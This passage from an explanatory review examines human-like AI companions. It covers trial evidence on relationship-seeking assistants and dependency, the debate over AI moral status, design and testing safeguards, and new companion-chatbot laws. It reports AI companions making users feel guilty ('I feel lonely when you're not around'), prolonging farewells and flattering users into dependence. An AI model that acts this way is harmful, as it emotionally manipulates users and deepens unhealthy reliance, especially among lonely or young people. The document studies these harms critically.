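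Attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, around λ = 0.5, and the most relationship-seeking version put some people off. An assistant that shows more human-like behaviours on a test such as AnthroBench therefore won't necessarily produce more attachment. The typical 2025 model was at about λ = 0.28, so newer models would move closer to the peak if relationship-seeking continued to rise.

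The AI's memory of participants had surprisingly little effect. They clearly noticed whether it remembered them, but its memory made them only slightly more inclined to see it as a friend and had no detectable effect on most other outcomes. This is a reason to give less weight to memory of the user, one of the 19 features on the paper's list, at least when people have short conversations over a month.

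Meanwhile, participants rated the relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than the distant one in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Separation distress rose over the same period, but it rose with every version of the AI, and mainly in the final week, when the daily conversations were about to end. Some of the distress may have come from losing a routine.

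None of this produced a measurable change in psychosocial health. The estimated effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The effect on social health, which covers loneliness and social connections, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These results make a large average benefit or harm within a month unlikely. They are weaker evidence about people who were already vulnerable or who talk to a companion for hours a day.

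Averages can also hide individual differences, so Kirk and colleagues looked for people who came to want the AI more over the month but like it less. They regard this combination as a sign of dependency forming, and 23.0% of participants showed it. They would expect one additional person to show it for every 23 given a relationship-seeking AI instead of a distant one. Their odds ratio of 1.28 implies rates of roughly 25% and 21% for the two groups. When they compared people who had both a relationship-seeking AI and personal conversations with people who had neither, they estimated one additional person for every 11.

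These numbers come from a comparison with an AI that the researchers had made unusually cold, so the difference from an ordinary assistant might be smaller. The statistical test was one-sided, so it could detect only an increase. The pattern depends on the direction in which someone's answers moved, so a person whose sadness rose from very low to fairly low could fit it.

### Attachment, dependence and addiction

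Psychologists use "attachment" and "addiction" more strictly than most people who write about chatbots. In attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it in distress, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from it. Addiction involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. They concluded that the 12 studies they reviewed showed meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction.

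The review covers few studies, and its authors had to reconstruct their selection after losing the original search records. It finds a lack of proof that such attachment exists, but doesn't rule it out. Some researchers read the evidence differently. Julian De Freitas argues that attachment theory does fit AI companions, including the urge to care for them, according to HBS AI Institute's *Future Proof with AI*. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments. Many of the users said that a chatbot dominated their thoughts, and others said they had tried to stop and failed, according to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*. Such accounts are a good reason to look for addiction in clinical studies, but they can't show how common it is.

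By the strict definition, Kirk and colleagues' main measure covers only one part of attachment, distress at separation. But Akbulut and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on that definition, because it requires only a bond strong enough to influence what a user does. Someone can stay up late to comfort a chatbot, for example, without meeting the criteria for any disorder. The review is a reason for assessors to describe what users do and feel, and to leave diagnosis to clinicians.

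### Are an AI's needs real?

Akbulut and colleagues say that users who feel responsible for an AI are serving needs that "are not real". They offer no argument for this, though they allow in a footnote that advanced future AI might not fit existing ideas of sentience. Freire and colleagues take a more careful sceptical view, arguing that behaving like a person is not adequate evidence of having feelings or rights.

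AI companies disagree about whether AI models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its Claude models. The company has said it is highly uncertain whether they have moral status, Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?*. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. In December, according to TechSpot, he also called protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous", arguing that telling them in training that their welfare matters would make them very hard to control. That could be a good reason not to train models this way, but it has no bearing on whether they can suffer.

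Anthropic's uncertainty doesn't justify the user's guilt, however. A model trained on human writing can produce the sentence "I feel lonely when you're not around" whether or not it feels anything, so the sentence is very weak evidence of loneliness. It would be safer to call the user's sense of responsibility unwarranted than false. The harm to the user is the same whether or not the AI feels lonely, and an assessor can look for it without settling that question first.

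But a developer's choices can affect whether the public believes AI is conscious. After four weeks, people who had talked to Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking AI scored 4.93 points higher on belief that AI is actually conscious than people who had talked to the distant one, although most still thought it was not. A single session had no such effect.

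## Choosing and testing protections

Developers first influence what users will believe and feel when they decide which human-like features to build. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that developers may be tempted to build such features because they can keep users engaged and emotionally reliant. The researchers want developers to check that a feature's benefits justify its likely harm before building it. They offer no formula for this and doubt that a standard one is possible, since the harms depend on context and may emerge only after repeated use. They also leave open the ethical questions of whether harms should count for more than benefits and whether to rule out any feature that could cause especially severe harm.

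### A worked example

Suppose a company plans to offer a relationship-seeking life-coaching assistant to 10,000 users. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, a relationship-seeking AI produced one extra case of possible dependency for every 23 people. At that rate, the company should expect about 435 extra cases (10,000 ÷ 23).

If the company gives one such case the same weight as one user who clearly benefits, the feature has to help more than 435 people, or more than 1,305 if harm counts three times as much. The company can avoid this calculation by ruling a feature out. That seems sensible for a line such as "I feel lonely when you're not around", which could make a user feel guilty and doesn't help with the coaching.

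The figure of 435 may not hold for a real product. The trial's comparison with an unusually cold AI probably inflates it. But life coaching is personal, and the trial's estimate of one case for every 11 people who had both a warm AI and personal conversations would give about 909 cases. People who seek a life coach may also be lonelier than the trial's volunteers and may use the product for years. The trial changed many features together, so it doesn't show which ones the company should drop.

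If the company only counted cases after launch, it also could not tell how many its design had caused without a comparison group. About 21% of people showed the same signs even with the cold AI, so if the company found 2,500 cases among its 10,000 users, about 2,100 of them would have occurred anyway.

### The case for useful human-likeness

In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) object that research on anthropomorphism, including "All Too Human?", focuses on risk and gives designers little guidance on when human-likeness helps. In their view, designers should adjust human-likeness to suit the system's abilities, the task and users' cultural expectations. They recommend conversational language in education, for instance, but less of it in finance. They also point out that some human-like habits, such as admitting mistakes or expressing uncertainty, can protect users by keeping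 them from expecting too much of an assistant.

Akbulut and colleagues concede much of this. They say the effects of anthropomorphic AI are often benign, and they want developers to decide case by case how much human-likeness to allow. They disagree with Xiao and colleagues mainly about where to start. They don't want developers to make assistants more and more human-like by default, whereas Xiao and colleagues suggest that human-likeness might need to start high to draw people in and then adapt. Kirk and colleagues' trial gives reason to be wary of starting high, because the warm AI's extra appeal mostly faded while users' attachment did not.

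Xiao and colleagues' recommended uses include empathy in mental health and friendly avatars for children's learning, which involve some of the people Akbulut and colleagues worry about most. Xiao and colleagues also warn that overly emotional healthcare chatbots can mislead children and older adults into trusting them too much. They ran no user studies, and they acknowledge that their framework assumes designers can control the features, which is often untrue of features that come from training. Their recommendations are best treated as possible benefits for a developer to test.

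### Testing with people

Akbulut and colleagues suggest questionnaires, interviews and "think-aloud" studies, in which participants describe their reasoning as they work. All of these depend on what people notice about themselves. People who do not realise that they rely too heavily on an assistant will not report it, so the researchers also recommend measuring behaviour with decisions like those users face.

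A tester could have the life-coaching assistant give bad advice in a simulated career decision, such as to resign before finding another job, then compare how many people follow it from a warm version of the assistant and from a plain one. Participants might take the advice even if they sincerely say they always make up their own minds. AnthroBench's users are simulated, so it can't replace a test with human participants.

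Long studies can detect effects that a questionnaire right after a conversation would miss. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults. The experiment found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier even if they enjoy the conversation. Kirk and colleagues found no clear effect on social health over the same period, but they had fewer participants and so were less able to detect a small effect.

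Who takes part in a study matters as much as how long it lasts. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games daily, and contacted them again four weeks after the study ended. In those four weeks, 22% of the chatbot group had used the chatbot, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing. This suggests that a companion chatbot isn't especially habit-forming for people who didn't choose to use one.

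*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But only 439 people returned for the second survey, and without random assignment it is hard to rule out that unhappier people were simply more likely to keep using the service. A developer could instead randomly give willing customers a warmer or a plainer version of the same assistant and follow them for months.

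Akbulut and colleagues also recommend experiments in a sandbox, a controlled setting separate from the public product, because some human-like features get into an assistant by accident. Reading conversations can also help. Freire and colleagues report that during early testing of GPT-4o's voice mode, OpenAI researchers noticed users saying things such as "This is our last day together".

Finally, Akbulut and colleagues want studies of who is most at risk, and mention lonely people, children and older people. An ordinary trial can miss harm to such groups. If one user in 20 belongs to a vulnerable group, a trial of 1,000 people will include only about 50 of them, enough to detect only a large effect. A developer would need to deliberately recruit more of them and have professional help available in case the trial harms participants.

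### Disclosure and repeated reminders

According to Akbulut and colleagues, there is near-consensus that an AI should tell users it is an AI. They consider failing to do so harmful in itself, because people who don't know what they are talking to can't make informed decisions. They also expect disclosure to reduce overreliance, and cite Karinshak and colleagues (2023), who found that people were less willing to endorse health messages labelled as written by AI. But those messages were meant to persuade people to get vaccinated, and readers learned something new from the label, whereas someone who has downloaded a companion chatbot already knows that it is an AI.

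For this reason Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt the value of repeated reminders. Both worked on the analysis of Replika posts that Akbulut and colleagues cite. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 that people in relationships with chatbots know they are talking to a chatbot and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding strengthens the attachment.

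They also think reminders could do harm. Telling isolated people that their one source of support isn't a person could make them feel lonelier. In the most extreme case, they warn, a reminder could lead to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. They don't oppose all reminders, but they want research on when to send them.

Their paper is an opinion piece, and the available experiments support it only in part. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies with 492 people. Participants had text conversations designed to build closeness quickly, with replies written in advance by either a person or a language model. In the emotional conversations, the AI's replies created more closeness than the human ones, but only when the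 researchers labelled the AI's replies as human. Knowing that a partner is an AI therefore seems to limit closeness, at least at first.

Evidence conflicts on whether people confide more in something they know isn't human. In an experiment with only 22 adults, described in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, people revealed more to a chatbot when researchers had introduced it as human. Shibuya (2026), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, surveyed 2,400 people and found something closer to what Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe. People who saw AI as non-human and also felt that it reasoned as they did had about 11 times the odds of having confided in it as a baseline group. But the survey can't show whether these perceptions came before the confiding, and this result doesn't separate the two perceptions.

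Both experiments tested how an introduction or label affects people who have just met a chatbot. A reminder could work quite differently for someone who has confided in the same companion for a year. Kirk and colleagues' participants, for instance, became attached even though they knew they were talking to an AI. The evidence justifies telling users clearly at the start that they are talking to an AI, and answering honestly whenever they ask. Developers should test repeated reminders before relying on them, and should measure users' distress as well as their attachment.

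### Changing what the assistant says

Developers can also make an assistant's replies less human-like. *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 ways to do this, drawn from earlier research and from chatbot replies that 350 people in the United States rewrote to sound less human. They include removing "I", expressions of empathy and customer-service phrases such as "I'll do my best to help you", and stating that the system is an AI.

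Some edits backfired. One participant rewrote the chatbot's claim that it had been a young teenager from 2008 to 2012 as "I was a young AI from 2008 to 2012", which still gives the chatbot a childhood. Adding "it may be" to an opinion made it sound less like a personal conviction, but adding it to a plain fact made the chatbot sound like a hesitant person.

A reply can become less human-like without becoming safer. Participants corrected mistakes because they regarded them as human. These corrections improve replies, but may also make an assistant seem more competent and encourage overreliance. Cheng and colleagues compiled their inventory to support future tests, and didn't measure whether the edits protect users. They found 11 earlier papers that proposed such changes, only five of which had tested whether the changes made a system seem less human. A developer who adopts any of these changes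 should repeat both the count of human-like behaviours and the tests with users.

### Protecting users who become attached

Some protections let the assistant stay friendly. If testing shows that friendliness leads users to share too much, Akbulut and colleagues suggest adding privacy-enhancing technology before release. They don't specify which, but storing less data, encrypting the rest and letting users delete it would limit the damage from a leak. Any of these would probably protect privacy better than a colder tone. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, also recommends letting users delete an assistant's memories and leave without guilt or emotional pressure.

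Akbulut and colleagues propose a way to refer risky situations to human professionals, to protect users who might become dependent or reach a crisis. The life-coaching company would have to decide what triggers a referral, who responds at night, and what to tell users beforehand. People may stop mentioning their worst problems if the trigger is too sensitive, but a trigger that misses serious cases will leave the assistant to handle them without human help.

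"Cognitive forcing" means making users think for themselves before they see the AI's advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who studied such measures in AI-assisted decisions. Some simply delay the advice. A life-coaching assistant could ask users to write down their own options before giving advice. This could reduce unthinking reliance on the advice, but there is no obvious reason it would make users less fond of the assistant.

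### Changing an assistant after release

If a developer discovers a risk only after release, removing the feature that causes it can also hurt people. In 2023 the makers of Replika added safety mechanisms that made its once-affectionate companions respond coldly. Users said they were "heartbroken" and compared the change to losing a loved one. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) found similar grief among Character.AI users when a chatbot was deleted or became inaccessible.

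Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers may need to explain to users why an assistant is changing, and that involving users in the change could reduce their distress. They cite no test of either measure. An explanation might help someone who would otherwise feel rejected, but it won't bring back the companion. Developers would do better to find problems that require such changes in a small trial, before thousands of people become attached.

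### What the law requires

Akbulut and colleagues address developers and say little about law. Since their paper appeared, several governments have made some of these protections compulsory. New York's law on companion chatbots is described in Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, and *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) gives its effective date. China's rules, which five government bodies issued together on 10 April 2026 according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, go much further. The duties to tell users about AI differ considerably:

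| Place | Applies from | What providers must tell users |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 5 November 2025 | At least every three hours, that the companion isn't human and can't feel human emotion |
| California | 1 January 2026 | Similar reminders, with a narrower focus on minors |
| China | 15 July 2026 | That they are dealing with AI, with a prominent alert if they show signs of dependence, and a reminder of time spent after every two hours of continuous use |
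| European Union | 2 August 2026 (date set in the AI Act of 2024) | That they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |

The EU's duty is closest to the basic disclosure that Akbulut and colleagues support. New York requires the kind of repeated reminder that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo criticise. Their objection hardly applies to China's two-hour reminder, which is only about time. But China's dependence alert goes to people who already seem too attached, and a reminder may hurt them most.

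China's rules cover services that simulate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't. The full text, in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation, contains counterparts to most of the paper's proposals:

- **Design:** Providers may not aim to replace users' social lives or make them dependent, and may not flatter users into dependence. They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.
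- **Testing:** Providers must carry out a safety assessment before launch, and again if they reach a million registered or 100,000 monthly users. The government also encourages them to use official sandboxes.
- **Privacy:** Users can copy and delete their chat records. Providers need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations, unless another law provides otherwise.
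- **Crises:** If a user's life or health is clearly in danger, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.
- **Leaving:** When a user asks to stop, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation.

The ban on prolonging conversations would cover the guilt-inducing farewells that researchers found on companion platforms. Some of the other duties will be harder to enforce, because a regulator must tell flattery that causes dependence from ordinary friendliness. The rules' own fines are also small, at most 200,000 yuan even when someone is harmed, but regulators can order a provider to stop the service.

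Several companies responded by removing features. Beijing Review's *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026) reported in July that the Chinese AI platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao had announced they were suspending customised characters, including romantic partners and recreations of dead people. Users of these characters may well feel the kind of loss that Replika's users did. China's rules require providers to warn users before ending a service, if they can, but don't require them to explain why or to involve users in the change.
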